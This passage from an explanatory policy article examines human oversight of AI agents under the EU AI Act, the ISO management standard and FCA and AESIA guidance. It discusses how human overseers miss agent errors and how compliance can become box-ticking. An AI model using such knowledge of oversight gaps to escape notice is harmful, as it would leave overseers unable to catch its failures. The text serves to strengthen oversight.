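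The ISO standard could also help, because it requires companies to review and approve the documents that their AI management system depends on, and to control changes to them. Each company decides which documents its system needs beyond those the standard requires, so the instruction file may or may not be covered.

Any of these routes could have missed the renamed table. The colleague on the billing team who renamed it neither oversaw nor used the agents, so the duties to train and inform people wouldn't normally cover that colleague. The company would have to add its own safeguard, such as requiring the engineer's approval for changes to billing table names during the migration.

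### An overseer without the means to oversee

Critics argue that oversight rules demand a human overseer without ensuring that the person can do the job. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one as saying that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once a human is looking over it. The experiments on people checking agents' work support this concern, since participants missed many errors even when they had the requirements and time to check.

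An inspector can easily confirm that a company has named an overseer and sent them on a course. It is much harder to find out whether the overseer would notice, on the third day of a run, that a rule was missing from the agent's context. Companies therefore have a reason to focus on what is easy to check. If the agent then causes damage, the overseer may end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little control over.

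Article 26 partly addresses these conditions, so the criticism is too strong if it means that the law ignores them. The article requires overseers to have authority and support as well as training, and it places the duty on the company instead of the individual overseer. But it sets no limit on how many runs one person may supervise and doesn't specify whether support includes enough time, so it's unclear whether the few minutes that OpenAI's researchers can spare for each hour of agent work would be enough.

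Regulators have answered parts of this criticism. The FCA accepts the main point in its warning against box-ticking, and by emphasising senior managers, it gives the people who control budgets and staffing a personal reason to make oversight work. This could protect overseers better than a rule about their training, although a company can still blame a junior employee internally. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14, which gives companies there more to work from than the legal text.

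The EU has mostly responded by delaying the high-risk rules. Its July amendment calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place before they apply. That order is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that its oversight is effective until someone has defined what effective means. But the delay leaves people who deal with high-risk systems without these protections for another year or more. The amendment also weakened the literacy duty, which made one of the conditions for good oversight less secure.

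Defenders of these rules can also argue that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan needs a person who can reconsider the decision and answer for it, even if that person rarely spots a mistake unprompted. This is a good reason to require a named person with authority, but not to treat that person as the main safeguard against drift.

The FCA's plan to extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near misses could provide better evidence. If firms had to report how they discovered each one, the regulator could compare how often an overseer, an automated check or a customer noticed the problem first. It would still need to audit ordinary runs to estimate how many failures nobody noticed.
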